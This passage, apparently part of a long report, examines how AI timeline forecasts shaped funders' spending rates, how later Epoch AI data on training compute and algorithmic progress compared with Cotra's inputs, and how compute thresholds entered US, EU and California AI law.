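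One objection in the analysis was that evaluations might show exactly when dangerous systems appear without making them safe. This problem is more serious if TAI is a few years away than if it is decades away, because there would not be time to wait for the results before starting work on solutions.

### Why a timeline should affect the rate of spending

A funder can invest its money and make larger grants later, but a grant meant to make the arrival of TAI go better does little good if TAI has already arrived.

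The simplest way to compare the two is to suppose that TAI has the same chance of arriving in every year in which it has not yet arrived. This chance is the hazard rate. If the median arrival date is M years away, the hazard rate is about ln 2 ÷ M, or 0.69 ÷ M, and the probability that TAI arrives within t years is

1 − 2^(−t/M).

A median 30 years away gives a hazard of about 2.3 percent a year, and a median 15 years away gives about 4.6 percent. The probability that money held for ten years arrives too late is then 21 percent with the 30-year median and 37 percent with the 15-year median.

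If investments return 5 percent a year after inflation, a dollar grows to $1.63 in ten years. Multiplying $1.63 by the chance that TAI has not arrived by then gives the expected amount of useful money.

| Median arrival | Yearly hazard | Chance of being too late after 10 years | Expected useful value of $1 saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2.3% | 21% | $1.29 |
| 15 years | 4.6% | 37% | $1.03 |
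| 10 years | 6.9% | 50% | $0.81 |
| 5 years | 13.9% | 75% | $0.41 |

If the yearly chance of transformative AI (TAI) is constant, saving money is better than spending it now only when the median forecast for TAI is more than about 14 years away. Cotra's median was 30 years away in 2020 and 18 in 2022, so both favour saving by this test. Her full forecasts favour it more strongly because they put less probability on the first decade than a constant yearly chance would. The 2020 report gave an 8 percent chance that TAI would be affordable by 2030. At that probability, a dollar saved for ten years has an expected useful value of $1.50.

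This test leaves out what an early grant can achieve. The first MATS cohort had five fellows, and by 2026 the programme was training around 100 at a time, several times a year. If the results of early grants grow like this, a funder that waits loses more than the 5 percent it earns on its investments. But MATS is one of the organisation's best results, so the results of a typical early grant probably grew much less.

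Funders also have reason to spread their spending over time, though over fewer years if TAI is likely to come soon. A project usually makes better use of its first million dollars than of its second, and a small field can train only so many people in a year.

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer tried to weigh such considerations together in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). Their tool takes the funder's own timeline as an input and calculates a spending schedule. They tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5 percent of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. At a 5 percent return, a funder spending 35 percent of its remaining capital each year would have only about 15 percent of its original capital after five years, while one spending 5 percent could continue almost indefinitely. Because the range is so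 wide, the model is stronger evidence that the assumptions matter than it is for any particular rate.

### The 2022 pause and the higher bar

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new "longtermist" commitments, those aimed chiefly at humanity's long-term future. The pause covered AI risk, pandemics and the growth of the effective altruism community, with exceptions for urgent grants that looked especially strong. Karnofsky cited the fall in Meta's shares and the growing number of people and projects competing for the money. FTX's charitable fund had given about $32 million to AI safety between February and August that year, and many of its grantees now needed another source of funding.

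The pause lasted only about a month. In January 2023 Karnofsky described its replacement in Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*. Team leaders ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months by how much good they expected the money to do, and Karnofsky merged the rankings into one list. He divided it into tiers and calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier.

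Under the new rules, staff would fund anything as good as the fourth tier, and the fifth tier under certain conditions. About 40 percent of the money granted in those 18 months would have met the stricter standard, and about 70 percent the looser one. Karnofsky gave 55 percent as a reasonable single figure. He still expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because so many more good projects now lacked funding.

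To choose the budget, he estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if it used up its longtermist capital over 20 to 50 years. At a 5 percent real return, it could spend about 8 percent of the starting capital every year for 20 years, or about 5.5 percent for 50 years. Karnofsky considered the difference small, but the same formula gives about 13 percent over ten years, so the choice of period matters much more for short periods.

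The plan also leaves a lot unspent if TAI comes early. After ten years, about 62 percent of the starting capital would remain under the 20-year schedule and 94 percent under the 50-year schedule. Karnofsky added that spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year rate. That implies Open Philanthropy was spending about 4 percent of this capital a year. This rate is below Cook and Corlouer's minimum and, at a 5 percent return, would never exhaust the capital.

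Karnofsky said the ideal method would compare grants, including ones the organisation might make in future, by how much each dollar reduced the probability of an existential catastrophe. A forecast of when TAI will arrive would belong in that calculation because it affects how many of the later grants would come in time. He had seen several attempts at the calculation and made some himself, but he did not trust any of the results enough to act on them. Cotra's probabilities could have influenced the budget this way, but Open Philanthropy apparently did not use them to do so. Karnofsky's plan allowed the spending rate to change later, which makes it less risky to choose a long period at the start.

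### The case for spending faster

Open Philanthropy later decided to keep the higher bar while trying to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks over the next few years. A forum commenter called this potentially "wildly conservative". The commenter wrote that the people who had thought most about AI timelines very often had medians under ten years, and many had medians under five. The commenter guessed that Open Philanthropy was spending at most $150 million a year on AI risk and had more than $20 billion available. Even after doubling, it would spend less than 2 percent of its money each year on a problem that might be settled within a decade.

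The hazard calculation supports this objection if one accepts the short timelines. With a ten-year median, money held for ten years loses value on average, even before counting the benefits of early work. The commenter's 2 percent figure is weaker evidence, because the $20 billion also had to pay for global health, animal welfare and the organisation's other causes.

Open Philanthropy replied that spending was low mainly because it lacked staff to investigate AI grants, and that it was hiring but could not find enough qualified people. The reply did not defend a longer timeline. If staffing was the main constraint, a sudden change of forecast in 2024 could not have increased spending very quickly, though an earlier belief in short timelines might have raised it by making recruitment more urgent in 2021 or 2022.

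The most direct evidence that timelines affected the budget comes from another forum discussion after FTX's collapse. Someone asked whether longtermist giving would fall when Alexander Berger, who had mostly worked on global health, took over from Karnofsky. One of the four people who decided such matters, evidently Moskovitz, replied that he expected it to rise. He thought Open Philanthropy was underfunding existential risks, partly because the FTX fund was gone and partly because his own AI timelines had shortened over about five years. The organisation had not used its full theoretical budget the previous year anyway.

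A major funder cited shorter timelines as a reason to give more, but that doesn't show that Cotra's report was responsible. The report came out in the middle of those five years, but GPT-3 and many other signs of progress also appeared in that period, and Open Philanthropy had been working with a similar forecast since 2016.

Other parts of the organisation's planning used much longer periods. Berger wrote in 2025 that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was approaching a level of spending that matched its founders' wish to give away their money within their lifetimes. Both founders were about 40. That goal depends on how long they live rather than on when TAI arrives, although a funder with such a goal might still spend its AI budget early.

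Technical AI safety funding more than tripled in 2025. In the letter reporting this, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Berger, explained that more capable AI had made safety experiments more practical, so the main limits were now funding and talent rather than a shortage of useful research ideas. A large request for proposals and a faster approval process helped staff spend the money. Berger also admitted that people with short timelines had predicted progress much better than he had, and that he had begun each of the previous few years half-expecting a slowdown. His expectations may have held spending back before 2025, but he did not say so, and the staff shortage is enough to explain much of the delay.

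### Prizes for changing funders' minds

Two funders offered money for arguments against their own views on AI. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund announced its AI Worldview Prize, with awards from $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its estimates of when artificial general intelligence would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The fund had put the chance of arrival by 2043 at 20 percent, which was lower than the estimate in Cotra's 2020 report and much lower than her revised forecast of August 2022. The fund collapsed before it could award the prizes.

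Open Philanthropy ran a smaller AI Worldviews Contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes for six essays. Entrants addressed how likely artificial general intelligence was by 2043 or how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. Two essays shared first prize and won $50,000 each.

Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued for longer timelines based on interest rates. If investors expected TAI soon, they would save less, because those who thought it would make them rich would want to spend some of that wealth now, and those who thought it would kill them would have no reason to save. Borrowers would then have to offer higher rates to attract money. Long-term real interest rates were low, so investors did not seem to expect TAI within 30 years.

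The reasoning is similar to that in the hazard example, but applied to everyone's savings. If interest rates do respond in this way, they are good evidence of what investors expected, but weaker evidence about TAI itself, because most bond traders may never have considered the possibility. Markets are usually hard to beat on questions that many investors study closely, but in 2023 few were studying this one.

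The other first-prize essay, by Quintin Pope, answered an argument about AI risk. Some researchers expected AI abilities to leap suddenly ahead of safety methods, as human abilities had leapt ahead of what evolution had shaped people to want. Pope replied that humans advanced so quickly because they began passing knowledge between generations, which earlier animals could barely do. He argued that AI systems already learn from a huge store of human knowledge, so they won't make a similar leap. If Pope is right, evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden loss of control, though other arguments for one might still succeed.

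Berger and Oehlsen later cited the contest as evidence that Open Philanthropy rewarded its critics. They wrote that the top prize had gone to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly challenged Open Philanthropy's thinking. They seem to have misremembered the winner, but both first-prize essays did challenge views common among Open Philanthropy's staff. They did not name any grant that the contest had changed. Open Philanthropy's AI spending grew in the year after it rewarded an argument that TAI was probably more than 30 years away.

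## Measuring the inputs: data on compute and algorithms, 2021 to 2026

Open Philanthropy also paid for research that could test Cotra's inputs. In 2020 she had only a few small studies of how fast spending, hardware and algorithms were changing. By 2026 Epoch AI had a public database of more than 3,200 machine learning systems. The new data suggest that she was nearly right about the growth of training compute but assumed far too little algorithmic progress. The size of this error is still unclear, and researchers disagree about what the estimates of algorithmic progress measure.

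### How Epoch AI began

Epoch AI grew out of a dataset that a few researchers at different universities and institutes began compiling in 2021. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used it to estimate the training compute of 123 notable systems. Open Philanthropy was already funding Jaime Sevilla, the paper's lead author.

Two months later, in April 2022, the paper's six authors and a software engineer, Edu Roldán, founded the organisation, at first called Epoch. It received $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy. Another research organisation, Rethink Priorities, acted as its fiscal sponsor and helped run it. Epoch soon had 13 staff and was trying to raise about $6 million for the two years from October 2023.

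In *Announcing Epoch*, Epoch AI's founders said they wanted to clarify when and how TAI would arrive, to help grant-makers, policymakers and technical researchers. They did not name Cotra's report as their reason for starting. They planned to collect data on trends in machine learning to help them choose parameters for forecasting models, which they would then use to identify the trends that most needed studying.

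This plan addresses the report's main weakness, and the two projects were closely linked. Davidson advised Epoch AI, and Hobbhahn co-founded it. Another founder, Anson Ho, wrote a visual guide to the report, one of the group's first publications. In the guide, Epoch used its data to urge caution about Cotra's trends. The group later built its own forecasting models, including GATE, a model of how AI automation affects the economy.

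### Training compute

Cotra's figures for spending and prices imply that the compute used in the largest training run would grow from about 10^23 FLOP in 2019 to 4×10^26 in 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. After 2025 it would grow about 1.9-fold a year. She noted that spending $1 billion on one run by 2025 was consistent with a 2018 OpenAI analysis. That analysis covered 15 systems and found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than elevenfold a year.

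Sevilla and his co-authors estimated each system's compute, plotted it on a logarithmic scale against publication date, and fitted straight lines to the points.

| Period and systems | Number of systems | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, regular scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Late 2015 to 2022, large scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

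The large-scale group consists of systems from big companies, beginning with AlphaGo, that used around a hundred times as much computation as others of their time. The division is debatable, because the researchers chose the group's members by intuition and found a statistical rule to justify the choice afterwards. But it explains why earlier estimates of growth disagreed so much. Growth looks very fast if the fitted line spans the jump to large models, and slow if the line starts just after it. One study that started after the jump, using data from 2018 to 2020, found a doubling time of more than two years.

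Sevilla and colleagues had data on only 16 large systems, and they warned that the slower growth they found among them might be noise. Later data suggest that they were right to be cautious. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. The largest training run in its summary, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP.

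That is very close to the 4×10^26 that Cotra's inputs imply for 2025, but partly because two errors cancelled out. She had expected developers to spend more and to get less computation per dollar than they did. In 2022 she raised her estimate of what a dollar would buy in 2025 to 3.8×10^18 FLOP. At that price, the Grok 4 run would have cost about $130 million, not $1 billion.

### Prices and training costs

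Hadshar lists three reasons why Cotra's 2020 estimate of computation per dollar was too low. Cotra based it on an older Nvidia chip, whose successor was two to three times as powerful. She used ordinary rental prices, but big companies paid a third to half as much. She also assumed that developers used a third of a chip's peak speed, a share that later rose to about half. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by a factor of 6 to 13.5, which fits Cotra's own conclusion that it was off by a factor of nearly ten.

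Those corrections change the starting level but don't settle how fast prices fall. Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, so a dollar buys 32 percent more each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the actual increase since 2023 has been 49 percent a year, a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch calculates this from the performance and inflation-adjusted price of the chips companies buy each quarter.

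Computation would become 16 times cheaper over ten years at Cotra's rate and about 54 times cheaper at the measured rate. But the measured rate comes from only about three years of uneven progress. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Measuring from one chip generation to the next could give a different rate, so three years of data are not enough to establish what will happen by 2040.

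Epoch AI estimates that training costs grew 3.5-fold a year. Cotra assumed fourfold growth a year until 2025, then about 1.4-fold. Her first rate was close to Epoch's, but she expected expensive runs too early. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, counting secret company runs. In 2023, Epoch still estimated that the most expensive run so far had cost less than $100 million.

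The three measured trends are consistent with one another. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, training compute should grow 5.2-fold, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch reports. This is a weak check because researchers usually estimate a run's cost from the chips and time it used.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about several of the same inputs in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts wrote forecasts and argued about them in teams. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the questions that Hadshar later compared with Cotra's inputs.

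| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost afterwards | 2–2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of compute price | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of requirement | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The superforecasters' spending forecasts were much too low. They expected a training run to cost $35 million at the end of 2024, but one had already cost more than that by 2023. They also expected spending to double every 8.4 years, which would bring it to about $300 million in 2050. At the growth rate Epoch has measured, costs would rise from $35 million to $300 million in less than two years.

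Many forecasters took what they thought training cost at the time and multiplied it by a modest amount. Some teams believed costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. Others expected companies to cut their budgets, or thought a shortage of text would keep models small. The forecasters who gave higher figures tended to start from company budgets or past national projects, as Cotra had done. This method worked better because it was based on what developers could pay if AI became valuable.

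The other rows are less comparable. The price question was about the retail price of a widely used processor, whereas Cotra forecast what a large AI company would pay for computation. The algorithms question covered only image classification.

The experts were closer to Cotra than the superforecasters, typically by about an order of magnitude. They had started with much higher estimates of spending in 2030 but lowered them after the discussions. Only five or six of the experts who answered these questions specialised in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 tournament questions with known answers by mid-2025. A good general record evidently didn't help much in predicting how much companies would spend on AI.

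Better inputs alone might not have changed the superforecasters' minds about TAI. Cotra's model, run with their own figures, gives about a 35 percent chance that TAI will be affordable by 2070. When asked directly, they put the chance of TAI by then at 3.75 percent, even though the survey's definition of TAI required only 15 percent growth in world output in a single year. Hadshar thought they were unlikely to accept the model's assumptions.

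### Why image classifiers suggested slow progress

Cotra's starting figure, the 16-month halving time, came from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown trained image classifiers from different years, stopping each when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. By 2019, the best classifier needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet to reach that accuracy. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* mentions that the trend line had only six data points.

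Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the estimated rate of algorithmic progress could change by a factor of about ten depending on whether the accuracy target was easy or hard. AlexNet's accuracy was easy to reach by 2019, and older methods could have reached it with somewhat more computation, so newer algorithms save only a limited amount. To match the best accuracy of 2019, an older method might need an extremely large amount of computation or might never succeed, so the saving is very large.

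The researchers collected the published results of more than a hundred image classifiers, each at its original size, so that they didn't have to choose a target accuracy. They then fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from computation, data and the year. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. Epoch AI's summary of the study, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, notes that this interval includes the earlier 16-month figure. Cotra's range of 24 to 42 months is almost entirely above it.

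### Adding time to a scaling law

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar method to the systems that matter more for TAI. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how a language model improves as it grows:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training text, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from data.

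They then replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow over time even if the real ones stay the same:

N_eff = N × 2^(t/T_N) and D_eff = D × 2^(t/T_D).

Here t is the number of years since a chosen starting date, T_N is the time better algorithms take to double the value of a parameter, and T_D is the time they take to double the value of a piece of text. Researchers can estimate how much scale helps by comparing models of different sizes from the same year, and how much algorithms have improved by comparing models of the same size from different years.

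Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates of improvement add up:

1 ÷ T_C = 1 ÷ T_N + 1 ÷ T_D.

For example, if better algorithms doubled the value of parameters every 24 months and of text every 12 months, the compute requirement would halve every eight months.

The researchers gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text. About 231 of these, from 2012 to 2023, had enough information to use. The researchers compared around 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fitting. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3. The ten best versions together gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

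Over ten years, a halving time of 8.4 months cuts the compute requirement about 20,000-fold, while the two-year halving time Cotra used for the medium-horizon anchor cuts it 32-fold. This difference is why Alexander blamed the halving time more than any other input for her late date.

Ho and colleagues inferred a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023 by extending the fitted rate over the whole period. Their data contained no example of such a large saving. Developers had also been making models larger while improving their algorithms, which makes it hard to separate the two effects.

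Ho has since become more doubtful about the precision of these estimates. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a personal essay from February 2026, he keeps the 2024 study's central estimate of about threefold a year, but with newer data the 95 percent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The study also assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption might exaggerate the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

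Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to 50-fold. Unlike the 2024 study, this estimate includes improvements in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason through problems or follow instructions. All these central estimates are well above the 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold annual improvement that Cotra assumed, but Whitfill's correction could bring the 2024 figure into her range.

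### Better data and larger models

A tenfold gain in efficiency every year would be hard to explain by new algorithms alone. Anson Ho compares GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two designs do not look that different.

Better training data may explain much of the gain, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers once trained models on large amounts of poorly filtered web text, and now choose or generate text that teaches the skills they want. Millidge suspects that Llama 2, an older model, would answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 far better than the newer Qwen3, but nobody tests for that.

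Some of the apparent saving in compute comes from how researchers count it. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, called the teacher. The small model DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. Researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher, so distillation looks like a large gain in efficiency. Distillation helps others copy an ability with less compute, but somebody has to train the large model first. For a forecast of when TAI first becomes affordable, the cost of training that large model matters most.

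Scale is the other likely explanation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual improvements by training small language models with and without them. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computation, and the combined gain from all the improvements tested was less than tenfold. Open Philanthropy also funded this work.

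They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one piece at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy level of loss and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Its advantage grew because its loss fell faster as they added computation, which is the same effect that made AlexNet a misleading target.

Extending the two curves to the size of a large training run in 2023 gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between parameters and data, which researchers learned from Chinchilla, adds another factor of 3.7. Including smaller improvements, Gundlach's group could account for a 3,360-fold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold estimate. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing make up 88 percent of that 3,360-fold gain.

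These figures depend on a very long extrapolation, from LSTM runs of less than 10^17 FLOP to about 10^22. Ho also points out that AI systems improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale. Both probably matter, but nobody has measured how much each contributes for models as large as current ones.

If the gains do depend on scale, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of transformers that activate only part of the network for each piece of text, which roughly halves the computation needed at any size. As developers train larger models of this kind, the models' advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. Progress measured against ordinary transformers is therefore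 zero.

Cotra's model treats spending and algorithmic progress as separate trends, so algorithms keep improving at the same rate even when spending slows. Algorithmic gains that depend on scale break this assumption. They could make the compute needed for something as demanding as TAI fall faster than tests on small models suggest, but developers would get the full benefit only if they trained very large models. Gundlach's group concluded that energy shortages, limits on chip supply or regulation could therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as growth in training compute.

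## From compute forecasting to compute governance, 2021 to 2026

Governments were already acting on chip supply when Gundlach's group wrote. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most powerful AI chips to Chinese organisations. By 2024 American and European rules also singled out AI models by how much computation developers had used to train them. Researchers use the term "compute governance" for policy that acts on AI through the chips and computation it needs.

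The case for compute governance has two premises. If more computation makes AI systems more capable, and only a few companies can make the chips, then a government can identify who can build the most powerful systems, count the chips they use and cut off the supply. Cotra's report is in effect a long defence of the first premise, but forecasting doesn't require the second. By May 2022 some researchers were saying that people had used the report's results in AI governance, though they gave no examples. The clearest example is Lennart Heim's work.

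### Heim's series

Heim, who had a background in computer engineering, spent about 300 hours on *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), a four-part series for the Effective Altruism Forum. He called Cotra's draft the most detailed work on AI timelines he knew of and built his forecasting chapter around it. Following her, he split affordability into price, spending and algorithmic progress.

Heim also broke down the 144-fold gain in computation per dollar that Cotra expected over roughly 20 years. More efficient transistors would contribute a factor of 3, and chip designs suited to deep learning a factor of 6. Economies of scale and recovering research costs over a longer period would contribute three further doublings. Most of the expected gain therefore did not depend on the traditional shrinking of transistors.

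He also expected manufacturers to design chips specifically for AI, as they had for Bitcoin mining, because enough customers would need the same kind of calculation. This specialisation makes regulation easier, because a government can control AI chips and leave ordinary computers alone.

Heim's chapter on governance was much shorter. Large-scale computation needs physical space, a lot of energy and a concentrated supply chain, a list that *Transformative AI and Compute* credits to Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier, who had published it earlier in 2021. Heim thought people in AI governance agreed more about computation than about most other subjects, since they generally wanted to keep it from less cautious developers. He also thought it somewhat likely that governments would tighten export restrictions on AI hardware within the next few decades, and that they might legally classify it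 as a weapon. The United States imposed its export controls about a year later.

So Heim took a forecasting framework from Cotra, but his reasons for thinking governments could control computation came from other sources. He also had other evidence for the first premise, including OpenAI's data on training compute and the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computation tend to beat hand-designed ones.

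### Older sources of the idea

Tim Hwang wrote about computation as a means of governing AI in 2018, two years before Cotra's draft. Sastry, Heim and others, who covered the subject in more detail, later credited him as among the first to write about it.

The same year, Amodei and Hernandez published *AI and Compute*, OpenAI's analysis of how fast training compute was growing. *AI and Compute* made it clear that leading AI research increasingly required very large computers. Amodei also advised Cotra on her report, so later policy papers that resemble it may have drawn on the same earlier work rather than on the report itself.

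The export controls have a third origin in the American government's desire to slow the technological progress of its rivals, especially their militaries, which did not depend on a date for TAI. If Open Philanthropy's money affected chip policy, it more likely did so through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which it had funded since 2019 and which published studies of AI chips and their supply chain in 2020 and early 2021. Open Philanthropy itself does not seem to have drawn a compute policy from Cotra's work at first. Muehlhauser's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written a few months after Cotra posted her draft, noted that the organisation had no concrete list of intermediate goals for AI governance.

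### Why computation is easier to govern than data or ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest statement of the case. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper identified four differences between computing power and the other things a developer needs.

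Compute is detectable because a large cluster needs a building with permits and a large power connection. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A published algorithm is much harder to withdraw. For example, the American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Its supply is also concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and Nvidia designed more than 90 percent of such chips in data centres.

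Some of these advantages are weaker than they look. Satellite images may reveal a data centre but not what runs inside it, and most large data centres mainly do ordinary computing. A regulator would still need reports from the owners, which could put privacy and trade secrets at risk.

Sastry and colleagues cite Cotra's report once in their main argument, alongside two later models, as an example of how governments could use computation to forecast AI abilities. Their case for the four properties doesn't depend on it. They rely on scaling laws, Sutton and Epoch AI's data to support the claim that computation drives progress. Their use of Epoch AI's data is the best evidence for an indirect influence, since Open Philanthropy funded Epoch AI and Heim had worked on the data. But the paper would need few changes if Cotra had never written her report.

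### Where the legal numbers came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first to put a training threshold into practice. Companies had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster reaches 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. At a third of full speed, which Cotra assumed developers achieve, it takes about five weeks.

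| Rule | Training threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26, and a cost of at least $100 million | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Signed, taking effect in January 2027 |

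The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold without a new law. In California, SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that pass its compute threshold and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

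None of these texts cites Cotra's report. Lawyers and legislators have instead explained the thresholds by reference to the models that existed at the time. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal review by Pistillo and others, 10^25 was roughly the level of the largest models then in use, and it covers GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The higher figure, 10^26, is about five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4 and is among the proposals to regulate only models larger than any already deployed. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored SB 1047, gave a similar reason in a letter to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, arguing that 10^26 was a clear way to exclude models that tests had already shown to be incapable of critical harm, according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024).

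It is very unlikely that anyone took a threshold from Cotra's anchors, which would have given much higher numbers. Her lowest anchor had a median of 10^28 FLOP in 2020, a hundred times the American threshold of 10^26, and her combined distribution was centred more than eight orders of magnitude above that threshold. On her assumptions, even the lowest median would not fall to 10^26 before about 2043. The comparison is not quite fair, because legislators were worried about help with weapons and cyberattacks, which may need much less computation than TAI.

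Cotra's influence on the choice of FLOP as the unit is harder to rule out. Her report did a lot to make FLOP a normal measure of AI progress among people who worked on AI risk, some of whom advised governments or wrote the papers that advisers read. Yet Hwang, OpenAI's 2018 analysis and the export controls would probably have led policymakers to the same unit even without the report.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

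A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve, because the same ability takes less compute to reach. If a dangerous ability took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 and the requirement falls threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, it takes about 4×10^24 by 2026, below both the European and American thresholds. At the slower rate Cotra used for her medium-horizon anchor, a halving every two years, it still takes about 3.5×10^25. A tenfold fall takes about two years at the first rate and nearly seven at the second, so a legislator who had relied on Cotra's rate would have expected a threshold to last about three times as long as the later estimate implies.

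Improvements after training widen the gap. Pistillo's review cites evidence that many such methods, including fine-tuning and better prompts, raise a model's abilities as much as using five times the training compute would, and that some match an increase of more than twenty times. European law partly addresses this by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data towards the total.

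The law's threshold counts the computation used in training but not inference, the computation a model uses each time it answers. A developer can train a smaller model and let it reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and keep the best. Either way, some of the computation moves from training to inference, where the threshold misses it. Adding inference to the threshold would be difficult because developers rarely publish figures for it and the amount depends on the question as well as the model.

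Sastry and colleagues replied that efficiency helps everyone, including the developers with the most computation. As long as larger training runs keep paying off, the most capable models will still come from a few companies that regulators can find. Those companies and the government would have some time to prepare defences before others can afford the same abilities. They also pointed out that wide deployment takes a lot of hardware, so the cloud companies that supply that hardware can still see large-scale inference.

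This reply is good when the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, but much weaker when it comes from a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, because a small group that gains that ability three years late may do just as much harm. Small specialised models can also be dangerous. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, it generated tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours. The 10^23 threshold for biological models was meant to account for this risk.

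The reply also depends on spending continuing to grow. Sastry and colleagues calculated that, if the trends continued, training the leading system of 2032 would cost about 2.2 percent of US output, more than twice the most Cotra thought a developer would ever spend. If spending levels off before then while algorithms keep improving, smaller developers will start to catch up, leaving less time to prepare defences.

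Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research division, went further in 2024 and argued that there was no clear scientific support for using computation to measure risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for SB 1047, conceded that thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but he thought they were still the best measure available and that their faults were a poor reason to do nothing. Pistillo and the other reviewers took a middle position, which seems right for the evidence they had. They held that crossing a threshold should lead to closer examination of a model but should not by itself settle whether the model is dangerous.

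Even that modest use requires someone to keep changing the threshold, and it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. A regulator has to lower it as algorithms improve to keep covering models with the same abilities, but raise it as training runs grow to keep covering only the leading developers. Grok 4's training run in 2025 already used about five times the 10^26 threshold, which had been set above every model that existed when it was chosen.

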